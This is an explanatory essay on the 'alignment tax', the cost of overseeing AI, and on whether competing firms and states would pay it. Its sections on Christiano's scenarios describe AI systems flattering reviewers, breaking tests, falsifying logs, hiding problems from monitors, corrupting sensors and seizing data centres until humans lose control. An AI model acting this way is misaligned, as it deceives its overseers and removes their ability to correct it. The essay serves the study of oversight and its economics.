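# The alignment tax: whether competing firms and states would pay for overseeing AI

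## Why the cost of oversight matters in an economy run by AI

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, extra time or lost capability involved in building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one that does the same work. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its user wants. Its developer might spend more on computing, release it later, or sell a model that is somewhat worse at the job. Firms and governments compete to build AI, so a developer that accepts these disadvantages may lose ground to rivals that do not. Much of the argument about the tax goes back to Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He described an economy that hands its decisions to AI and gradually loses the ability to check them.

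### Training on what people can measure

Developers can train an AI system on the results of its actions. Christiano (2023) described the process in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers. A large neural network proposes actions, and people carry them out, measure what happens and score how much they like it. This score is the reward, and training adjusts the network to propose actions with a higher expected reward. Nobody needs to know why an action works. Christiano compared this to breeding an organism by selecting for how well it does, while ignoring how it makes decisions. He argued that the less people understand about a field, the more they will have to train AI this way.

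The loop depends on measurement, but much of what people want is hard to measure, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as clicks or reported profit, in its place. The proxy and the goal often rise together, but a system may find a way to raise the proxy alone. Christiano's examples in the talk range from mild to severe. An AI that writes software might flatter the person who reviews its work, or write code that makes the reviewer's tests malfunction. It might falsify the logs so that an error never shows up, or replace the remote-access software on a server so that an investigator cannot find out what went wrong. People can give such behaviour a low reward when they catch it, but Christiano thought it unclear whether training would then teach the system to stop or only to avoid what people would notice.

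A system that falsifies its logs may understand its user's wishes very well, but it lacks intent alignment, which means trying to do what its user or owner wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, explained the idea with a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. If the assistant buys apples because he doesn't know the employer prefers oranges, he still counts as aligned, since he was trying to do what the employer wanted. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and the objective it was trained on does not settle the matter, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and they still pursue many other things.

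### How an economy drifts toward proxies

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extended the problem from single systems to a whole society. In its first example, trial and error can reveal how to persuade a voter named Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because no quick experiment gives the answer. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's real control over resources. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies, but only when the results can be scored.

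Suppose institutions delegate more and more to AI systems that pursue easily measured objectives. Companies, measured by profit, at first earn it by delivering value to consumers, but later earn much of it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable firms and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. For a time, people notice these failures and improve the measures. As the economy grows more complicated, improving them becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people delegate that too, again to systems with an easily measured objective.

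Christiano expected no clear moment at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the new state of affairs was worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states might put on the brakes. They would then "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", and this is the point at which the cost of caution enters the argument. (Part II of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The argument about cost does not depend on it.)

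A proxy can fail without harming anyone, which gives some reason to doubt Christiano's scenario. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation problems in the late 1940s, later used a computer to plan his own diet. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. But Dantzig could read the menu and refuse it, and he had no rival who stood to gain by following it, whereas Christiano's scenario removes all three of these protections.

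*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) looked more closely at how competition contributes to the problem. Most firms and governments have short-term objectives such as profit or re-election. A leader who knows that AI trained on a proxy will do damage in the long run may still deploy it, because a leader who declines will probably miss those objectives and lose influence to someone who did not. Economists call this a collective action problem, because everyone might prefer restraint but no one gains by being restrained alone. Clarke's modern example was a police chief who knows that a predictive algorithm is biased but has a fixed budget and a crime rate to bring down. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted the example because it is not obvious that people would give up lower crime and lower costs to remove the bias. Shah preferred Clarke's historical parallel, the British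 colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because of the other chiefs, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first. By the time the British turned to confiscation and war, the Māori had lost much of their control over their own future.

### A world that people judge by its results

In 2021 Christiano wrote a second story, longer and more concrete, which shows the same drift in a society that is trying hard to prevent it. It opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, and direct investment based on forecasts and audits from other AI systems. Defence contractors use AI to design drones. The American defence establishment does not know what a war would now look like, and its first priority is making sure the boom goes as fast in the United States as in China.

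Then people no longer understand what the robots in a factory are doing or why one design beats another, so they can't train a system to produce factory designs that look good to them. They rely on results instead: the products sell, the numbers in the investment accounts go up, and the cities come through the simulated wars unharmed.

Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter based on revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city look fine. People respond sensibly. They penalise an adviser when a fraud comes to light months later, so that the next generation of advisers avoids anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud. They also audit the auditors and add satellites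 and cameras, so that anyone who corrupts one camera still has a hundred others to deal with.

All of this works for a while, and the economy keeps getting stranger. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. Many people are frightened, and they could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, as each government can see from AI forecasts. When drones begin to steal and kidnap, governments do find a solution, which is to use surveillance to trace each attack and hold someone liable for it. Governments can tell in advance whether a proposed rule would make their country less competitive, and they strongly prefer rules that would not, so the safeguards that survive are those that barely reduce competitiveness.

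In the end no one can check the safeguards either. Some of the AIs that monitor other AIs report that all is well. Others, which people have trained to be more suspicious, always report a danger but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human would follow, so people stop listening. The AIs being monitored have learned to keep trouble out of the records, and the surest way to do that is to take control of the records. They corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the training data with good news, and by then the humans who might interfere are dead or powerless.

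Christiano described this scenario as a case in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also assumed that every machine generalises faithfully from its training and really does pursue what people would judge to be good in hindsight, which leaves the objective itself as the only fault. He thought this assumption was one of the least realistic parts of the scenario. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, he wrote that his median outcome was one where people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

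When a reader of the second story asked why its people never replaced their misaligned systems, Christiano replied that they knew of no aligned method that was "similarly useful". In other words, the alignment tax was too high, or no aligned method existed at all. Another reader asked why researchers in the story had not used AI to help supervise AI. Christiano replied that they had, using the methods then under discussion or better ones, but that it had not been enough. The story is therefore poor evidence that people would refuse to pay for good oversight. It shows what might happen if good oversight did not exist, or cost more than any country would accept on its own.

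### The proposed remedy and its price

The remedy those readers had in mind is amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, in which people judge an AI system's work with the help of other AI systems. One model might point out flaws in another's code, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. People need this help because companies train language models using human ratings of the models' answers. When the answers become too hard for raters to judge, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns, training may reward behaviour that merely looks good, such as flattery or misleading information. In the terms of Christiano's stories, the rating has then become another proxy. Help from AI is meant to keep the rating close to what people care about, even when the work is too long or too technical for a person to follow unaided.

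The case for worrying about the cost of this remedy is a chain of four claims:

1. AI that pursues proxies wins out because real goals are costly to judge.
2. Amplified oversight could judge real goals well enough for developers to train on them.
3. That oversight costs money, time or capability, and the cost is an alignment tax.
4. Competitors who skip the oversight escape the tax and gain on those who pay it.

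Researchers have not yet shown that overseers can reliably judge what AI systems do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. Some of their errors were on different questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored 78.0%. The assistance that the study tested did not achieve this large gain. When raters saw three candidate answers from a model, with reasons, their accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, in which a model split the task into parts and filled in most of them, produced a similar fall. The raters were crowd workers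 and the comparison was not a controlled experiment, so better forms of help may exist, but the results suggest that a company could pay for assisted oversight and get raters who catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

It is much less doubtful that oversight costs something. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes the drawbacks of a narrower task, monitoring for users who try to misuse a model. Monitoring can flag harmless requests, slow the model's replies, and be very expensive to run. Human reviewers are generally far slower than any automated check. Judging whether an AI's investment plan or factory design serves its owner would presumably take more work than monitoring for misuse, though how much more depends on the method and on how quickly the tasks get harder.

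Competitors may gain by skipping oversight, depending on what their customers and governments can see and on whether bad AI hurts its owner quickly or only hurts everyone slowly. A company will lose clients if its AI adviser buys into Ponzi schemes, but it may gain them if the adviser raises the figures in the account by means that no client can follow. Society also cannot count on correcting the mistake later. Christiano told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have made a collective system much more powerful than themselves, it could stop them from undoing the change.

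It is still unclear whether competing firms and states would pay for amplified oversight if it worked. A separate question is whether the pressure toward proxies would disappear if researchers made oversight so cheap that hardly anyone had a reason to refuse it.

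## Christiano's demand that aligned AI be competitive

Christiano did not want AI safety to depend on whether firms and states would pay for it. In a February 2017 essay, he asked researchers to look for competitive alignment techniques, meaning ones that yield AI about as capable and cheap as the best AI anyone could build without them, and available about as soon. He observed that a developer can easily avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much the developer has to sacrifice.

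### What the demand requires

Ideally, aligning a system would take no extra engineering for each field in which people use it, and little more data or computing power than building an unaligned one. It also wouldn't require or rule out any particular technique. Having to write safety rules by hand for every branch of medicine would violate the condition on engineering. A method that worked only on systems whose reasoning people can read would limit developers to techniques that produce such systems, while a rival who ignored the method could use whatever worked best.

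In a 2018 interview, Christiano gave an example of how restricting an AI can make it less useful. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can reject everything they don't understand. If they reject it all, they permanently lose a large range of things the AI could do for them, even if they add more computing power.

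In the 2017 essay, Christiano also sets an exact test. He would count a strategy as a success if its additional costs were "sublinear", meaning that the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and run-time overhead (the extra computing each time someone uses the system) falls towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful.

Let N be the resources that the unaligned system would use, and suppose that aligning it takes an extra cN^a, where c and a are constants. The overhead, which is the extra resources as a share of N, is then cN^(a−1). As N grows, the overhead shrinks towards zero if a is below 1 and grows without limit if a is above 1. In an invented example, the overhead starts at 10% and N grows 100-fold. With a = 0.6, the extra resources grow only about 16-fold, so the overhead falls to about 1.6%. With a = 1.1, they grow about 158-fold and the overhead rises to about 16%.

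| Alignment cost grows as | Overhead at the start | After 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.6 | 10% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| N | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| N^1.1 | 10% | 16% | 25% |

Only the trend in overhead counts in this test, which gives some odd results. A method with a constant 1% overhead fails, though few firms would go out of business over 1%. A method that starts with an overhead of 50% and has an exponent of 0.6 passes, but N must grow about 18,000-fold before the overhead drops below 1%, and a firm that adopted the method early might not survive that long. The type of expense also matters. If researchers solve a problem once, the expense shrinks as a share of a growing budget, whereas run-time overhead recurs with every use.

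Christiano also asked that techniques be scalable, so that they keep working when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Scalability affects competitiveness because if a technique breaks with each new generation of models, researchers have to keep replacing it, and developers again face a trade-off between alignment and capability. Christiano thought repeated replacement would be acceptable as long as the work on alignment stayed modest compared with the spending on capabilities. He also thought it very easy to be too optimistic about that in advance.

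### Why Christiano set the bar so high

One of his reasons is that it is very hard to say how uncompetitive a proposal is. If a proposal forbids some technique, anyone can see that it isn't competitive in general, because the technique might turn out to be important. But the size of the disadvantage depends on how useful the technique will be in systems that don't exist yet, so a researcher who guesses that it will probably be tolerable has little to check the guess against. Christiano thought the stricter standard would keep researchers honest. He similarly wanted methods that work across a very wide range of techniques, because a method that can handle every situation people foresee is more likely to handle the ones they don't.

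His other reason is that nobody can adopt an uncompetitive technique alone without falling behind, so its use would need global coordination. Without coordination, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from someone who wants unaligned AI. This is a race to the bottom, a collective action problem in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do. Governments could stop it with a common rule, which binds every competitor and so puts none behind. Christiano expected such rules to be very hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries.

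These two reasons don't support equally strict demands. Christiano accepted that society will be able and willing to pay "some efficiency cost", and that coordination gets harder as the cost rises. If that is right, a 2% tax is better than a 20% tax, but reaching zero has no special importance. The case for aiming at zero comes mostly from the difficulty of estimating costs in advance. Aiming at zero is then advice about choosing research projects, and someone could accept it while believing that the world would cope with a moderate tax.

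Christiano also thought that competition was only part of the problem. In the 2018 interview he first called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. Without it, people with secure property could take things slowly, but in the actual world whoever advances faster ends up with a larger share of resources, even without a war. He then added that most people want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, even if nobody forced them to hurry. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without competition. An alignment technique with less overhead would help with both impatience and rivalry, while an agreement between rivals would mainly help with rivalry.

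### The unaligned benchmark

Measuring the alignment tax requires a baseline. In March 2018 Christiano proposed using an unaligned benchmark, the most capable system that developers could build without regard to alignment. He kept a few specific algorithms in mind as benchmarks and described one in detail.

The system has several parts, trained in parallel. A policy proposes actions, and a value function estimates how well they will turn out. Both learn roughly as DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero did, by searching ahead through possible moves and training the networks to predict what the search finds. A generative model predicts what the system will observe after each action. A reward function predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and observations, and it learns from people's scores for the sequences the system rates most promising. Christiano thought such a system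 might decisively outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

Christiano also thought the benchmark design would be unsafe. Once its actions became too complicated to follow, people could judge a plan only by its predicted observations, which are another proxy. The networks might also learn goals that happen to produce high scores during training but lead to different behavior afterwards. Christiano hoped to modify the design so that it performed nearly as well as the benchmark but did nothing terrible. One modification was a form of amplified oversight, which had to be good enough to train the system safely without adding significant overhead.

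Christiano argued that the further an aligned system falls short of the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and "take their chances". Comparing a system with the benchmark is a stricter test than asking whether it is useful or profitable, since a firm can sell a very useful product and still lose to a better one. The tax also depends on the choice of benchmark. An addition that is a small handicap for one design may be a large one for the next, so a technique that matches today's best unaligned system could fall behind when rivals change their methods.

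### Paying the tax or reducing it

The name for this shortfall, "alignment tax", came a little later. According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of the term is in a talk Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In February 2017, the same month as Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky estimated how much longer it would take to build an aligned AI. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI, while the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that is less. Its programmers might have to build a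 second AI to inspect the first, for instance, and any human who had to approve major steps would limit the speed of the whole process. He pointed to other fields where safety is expensive. NASA had produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding.

These comparisons make a tax near zero seem unlikely, at least for the first powerful systems. They are less helpful for judging whether anyone would pay the tax. A space agency pays for careful engineering because it loses the rocket if the engineering is bad, but the developer of an AI system that slowly erodes everyone's control over the economy bears only a small part of the damage.

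The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises the two kinds of response that Christiano distinguished in his talk. People can try to get the tax paid, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. Or they can try to reduce it, by improving the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. A developer will use the aligned version once the tax is no higher than it will accept. If the tax is 10% and a firm will accept only 5%, researchers could halve the tax, or a common rule could make 10% acceptable to the firm by imposing it on its rivals too.

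Of the two ways to reduce the alignment tax, improving algorithms that are easy to align is harder to reconcile with Christiano's 2017 demand that aligned AI be competitive. His example was a system with beliefs that people can interpret, rather than an opaque network that developers shape by trial and error. He said that many academics preferred this approach and that it was also the view at MIRI. But it makes the tax small only if the interpretable system performs about as well as the opaque one. Until then, insisting on this approach restricts developers to a weaker technique.

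The tax also covers only part of what could go wrong. In Christiano's overview slide, *AI alignment landscape*, alignment is one branch of making AI go well, alongside making AI competent and coping with its effects on society. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, noted in its summary that the slide applies the tax to alignment and not to competence, and that better coordination can help with more than the tax. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, the resulting debate gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text and practice in deciding together when not to release a model.

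Christiano mostly worked on reducing the tax, but in the 2018 interview he said that how people behave, including how much they invest and whether they can reach agreements, probably makes more difference to the outcome than technical research done in advance. But behaviour is harder to change. He said that increasing advance research by 10% would be incredibly cheap, while a similarly large change in how people act would be an "epic project".

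### Whether the demand is too strict

Rohin Shah liked the research directions in the 2017 essay but was torn about its demands, which he thought were very difficult to meet and perhaps unnecessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to look for methods that would certainly be sufficient, and to relax a requirement only after finding a fundamental obstacle to it. Shah replied that a requirement can be impossible to meet without anyone being able to show that it is. Researchers might spend years trying and failing to build a system that they know is robust, without discovering why they can't. If the systems that people actually train then turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, most of that research would have been wasted.

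Christiano's essay gives a partial answer. He saw no fundamental obstacle yet, and he argued that finding one would be valuable in itself, because people could then prepare institutions for a world without a complete solution. This helps only if researchers can recognise such an obstacle. Shah doubted that they could, because experiments give researchers intuitions about which problems are hard but seldom prove that one is impossible, and he was pessimistic about purely conceptual work. He held the latter view loosely, though, because conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important.

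Shah's example was about robustness, and the objection seems weaker when applied to cost. A search for guaranteed robustness may produce nothing usable, but cutting the cost of alignment from 20% to 5% makes coordination easier even if researchers never reach zero. They would waste effort if they kept working to remove the last few per cent when every serious competitor would already pay that much.

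A reader asked Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who had also written about whether alignment techniques would be competitive, whether a tax of even 1% made a strategy insufficient. The reader thought 0% was unrealistic, since a process that includes humans is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. But the reader suspected the real worry was that, beyond some point, the aligned system could not do the work at all, even with extra time, money and computing power. The tax would then jump to 100%. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls this extreme "Max Tax": a developer can only deploy an unaligned system or go without the benefits of AI. At the other extreme, "No Tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to skip it.

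A permanent 1% overhead fails the 2017 test if the test is read literally, but this seems to matter little, since Christiano himself expected society to bear some cost. A limit on what aligned systems can do matters much more, and a measured overhead can hide it. An aligned system might have a 1% overhead on every task that researchers have tried and be useless on the harder tasks that decide who wins a market or a war. Another reader suggested that the trade-off might shrink with experience, and that better human feedback could even improve performance.

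The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a less demanding standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, which distinguishes "fully competitive safety" from "adequately competitive safety". Fully competitive safety would let a developer safely build AI up to the most powerful that is physically possible while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals, so the tax would have to be extremely low. Adequately competitive safety requires only a tax low enough that no loss of control results, given the competitors who actually exist. Carlsmith defined loss of control as AI systems seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and becoming the dominant actors on the planet.

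Carlsmith thought the adequate level was enough, partly because nearly everyone has a reason to avoid losing control of their own AI. A reckless developer might become more careful after learning more about the risks or getting safety techniques from a rival. People also don't need to work out today how to align the most powerful AI possible. If they can safely get help from the first superintelligent systems, those systems can work on the next step, or warn that they can't find a safe one. Carlsmith was also willing to give up or delay some of the benefits of AI for safety, an outcome he called "costly non-failure".

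This describes what people need more accurately than a tax of zero does, but it is hard to use as a target. Whether a 10% tax is adequate depends on how large a lead the careful developers have and how reckless the others are, and researchers choosing a project years ahead know neither. Christiano doubted that the leaders would have much room for a tax. He expected the first developers of very capable AI to work in a world already full of AI that was almost as good, where they could not be picky about how they used theirs. Carlsmith acknowledged that a developer could solve the alignment problem in his sense and still be too late, because it held too small a share of power or because its solution could not keep up in a continuing race.

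Carlsmith's standard also leaves out some of the harm in Christiano's account of the economy. Carlsmith did not count it as a loss of control when people hand power to AI voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, though he agreed that the results could be bad. By this standard, a police chief who knowingly deploys a system that lowers reported crime without preventing any has not lost control of it. Carlsmith relied on people's wish to avoid being overthrown by their own machines, but that wish gives the chief no reason to pay for better oversight.

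## What the alignment tax consists of and how it is counted

A 10% alignment tax could refer to money, lost capability or extra months of work. Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, separated these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned model it came from. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a trained but unaligned model into one that is aligned enough to release.

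Leike's examples came from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, which suggests that the development tax is proportionally smaller for larger models. In practice, he added, companies put bigger teams on aligning bigger models. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code.

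Leike did not expect the shorter delay to last. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers need amplified oversight, and in 2022 they were still building the infrastructure for it. A company might therefore speed up its existing process every year and still face a long delay when it has to replace that process.

### Turning lost performance into extra computing

A lower test score is hard to compare with a cost in money. Leike suggested measuring the loss by how much more computing the aligned model would need, each time someone uses it, to regain the lost score. Suppose the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model has a lower score, Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more run-time computing to raise its score from Z′ to Z, the tax on that capability is T%.

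One way to use more computing is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match the unaligned model's one, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100%. Leike also imagined a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but by his own definition it is 30%. Out of every 100 tasks, 90 take one answer each and 10 take four, for a total of 130 answers, compared with 100 from the unaligned model. Leike counted all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have needed one anyway.

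If a share p of the computing becomes k times as expensive, the overhead is p(k − 1). In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Gooen (2026) used similar arithmetic to argue that competing developers could still use very expensive oversight. If a developer spent 100 times the usual amount on the most dangerous 0.1% of an AI system's actions, the whole system would cost only about 10% more. Gooen suggested doing this for work such as developing frontier language models and major corporate database migrations. Companies could also confine the dangerous steps to a few places, as they already do when they give only a few employees access to the bank account.

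| Case | Share affected (p) | Cost multiple (k) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers on every task | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| Four answers on a tenth of tasks | 10% | 4 | 30% |
| Intensive checks on the most dangerous actions | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |

The result depends on measuring p as a share of computing, not of actions. A database migration takes far more computing than an ordinary request, so one action in a thousand might account for 2% of the computing, and the overhead would then be 198%. Someone also has to pick out the dangerous actions. That is plausible for a single step that could cause a catastrophe, but less so for the financial advice and police work in Christiano's scenario, where harm builds up over a great many ordinary decisions.

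Leike's measure has some gaps. It gives a separate figure for each capability, so a figure for the whole model depends on how much people use each one. His examples leave out the cost of judging which answer is best. In the "Max Tax" case, where no amount of extra computing restores the lost score, T is infinite rather than 100%, because a 100% tax on Leike's scale only doubles the computing bill.

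A very large tax may still be affordable if it falls on a small part of the budget. Leike considered this for AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose that, before any tax, the computing for this research costs 1% as much as developing the next generation of AI. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, bringing the research to 11% of the development cost. A 100-fold tax would bring it to 101%. Leike thought that a 10-fold or even 100-fold tax might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. These systems don't compete for customers, so no rival can undercut them, but delays still matter because AI capabilities may advance faster than the research. He also warned that the taxes could compound if each generation of AI had a much higher tax than the last.

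### Which cost decides a competition

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had earlier sorted these disadvantages by the kind of competition in which they matter. It calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. Kokotajlo then sketched three futures to show when each kind of competitiveness is decisive.

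In "FOOM", one project's AI reaches a level at which it improves extremely fast and gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. The finishing date matters most, so a rival whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days later. In "Gradual Economic Takeover", billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and the designs that spread are those with the best combination of cost and performance. "Final Conflict" adds a struggle of almost a decade between powerful factions, fought mostly through propaganda and alliances. The faction with the cleverest AI advisers wins, and the advisers' price matters much less.

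Kokotajlo applied this to iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for building AI by training it to imitate people and then scaling it up while keeping it aligned. He tentatively judged that it could be ready fairly soon but would be less competitive on cost and performance. That combination would suit FOOM better than the gradual takeover, the future closest to Christiano's drift toward proxies. Kokotajlo also thought competition would take time to strip AI systems of features that people value but that aren't needed to compete. He hoped for a moderate race to be ready first, short enough to limit this process but long enough for people to align their systems.

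*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two kinds. A training method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. One of the proposals trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, while overseers inspect it during training. The training might be uncompetitive if the model never became transparent enough to pass inspection. Even if training succeeded, the finished system might be uncompetitive if some problems need sudden insight and people cannot break them into easier parts.

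| What the aligned system loses | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at the task | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Money or computing at each use | Performance tax, converted into computing | Cost | Performance |
| Money spent on building it | Development tax | Cost | Training |
| Time before release | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training |

Amplified oversight can fall under several of these headings. Using it to train a model adds to the cost of building and to the delay, while using it to check what the model does after release adds to the cost of each use. Under Hubinger's test, the answer also depends on which team does the oversight. A team six months ahead can spend three months on oversight and still finish first, but a team level with its rivals cannot.

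A firm that sells AI services has to worry about all of these costs. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch to another. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. It estimates that a supplier who charges 10% more for a given model loses slightly more than 10% of its usage in the short run, which would leave its revenue almost unchanged. The estimate is preliminary, and customers may respond more strongly when they have longer to switch.

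Delay may be worse for a seller. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually kept first place for only a few months, and that none of the top ten models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. If rivals don't wait, a three-month delay could use up much of a model's time at the top. The number of companies and groups with models on OpenRouter nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, although *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) had argued that worries about small taxes assume an efficient market and that AI would probably become a slow, comfortable oligopoly instead.

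A firm that uses AI sees the price and how well the model does the firm's own work. On OpenRouter, programmers relied on models near the frontier, while translation mostly ran on much weaker ones, so a small loss of ability at the frontier would matter to a software company but hardly to a translation service. Some buyers also pay for assurance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the examples of banks, healthcare providers and public administrations, which need auditable records and a supplier they can hold liable. Evidence of good oversight could be part of what these buyers are paying for.

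For a state at war, speed and performance matter more than money. In an AI strategy memorandum (US Department of War, 2026), the US Secretary of War told officials to approach risk as if the country were at war. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted new models deployed within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Because the 30 days start at release, a supplier could spend an extra year on alignment beforehand and still meet the deadline, but the department might then fall behind a foreign military whose suppliers had not waited.

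### The choices behind an estimate

Measuring the tax requires choosing a baseline. Leike compared an aligned model with the pretrained model it came from, which has learned to predict text but isn't trying to help anyone. Christiano's unaligned benchmark is a stronger competitor, since developers who ignored alignment would surely still train their system to be useful. Suppose a pretrained model scores 40 on some test, an aligned assistant scores 70, and an assistant trained only for usefulness scores 75. Alignment has then raised the score by 30 points relative to Leike's baseline and lowered it by 5 relative to Christiano's. The 5-point loss matters more to someone deciding whether to adopt the aligned assistant, because the pretrained model was never a serious alternative.

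An estimate also has to assume a fixed level of safety. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) drew a separate curve for each amount of risk that people might tolerate, showing how much they must invest in safety as a technology becomes more capable. If people understand a danger well and mainly need backups against accidents, the curves lie close together, and extra safety takes fairly little extra investment. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A method with a 2% overhead could therefore be well worth using or nearly worthless, depending on how much risk it removes. Experience may not show which it is. As *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) points out, a system with a 1% chance of a terrible failure will usually work, so its success doesn't prove that people were right to skip the precaution.

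The same percentage tax can add very different amounts to a model's total cost, depending on whether it applies to one-off or recurring costs. Suppose a model costs $100 million to build and $900 million to run over its lifetime. A 10% tax on building it adds $10 million, or 1% of the total, while a 10% tax on running it adds $90 million, or 9%. Cotton-Barratt also distinguished problems that people solve once, as builders did when they adopted fire-resistant materials, from problems like computer security that need continual work. He expected most dangerous technologies to involve a mixture, with safety's share of spending rising to a peak and then falling to a lower permanent level. He guessed that the height of the peak matters most for coordination. A company that could easily afford the permanent cost could still go out of business during the peak.

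Finally, whoever bears the tax may not be the one who benefits. If a company funds alignment research and publishes it, its rivals can use the results for free, so the company falls behind while lowering the tax for everyone else. When a cautious model refuses a harmless request, much of the loss falls on the customer and may never appear in the developer's accounts.

### Whether the tax can be negative

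Some researchers argue that alignment can make AI more useful, in which case the tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) uses RLHF as its main example. RLHF made language models less toxic and much better at conversation and other tasks, and every leading company adopted it, including some that seemed to care little about alignment. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* argues that a constraint can make a product valuable. A pretrained model can produce a far wider range of text than a fine-tuned one, but most of it is no use to a business. Some abilities, such as planning billions of years ahead, have no buyers, so developers could remove them at almost no cost.

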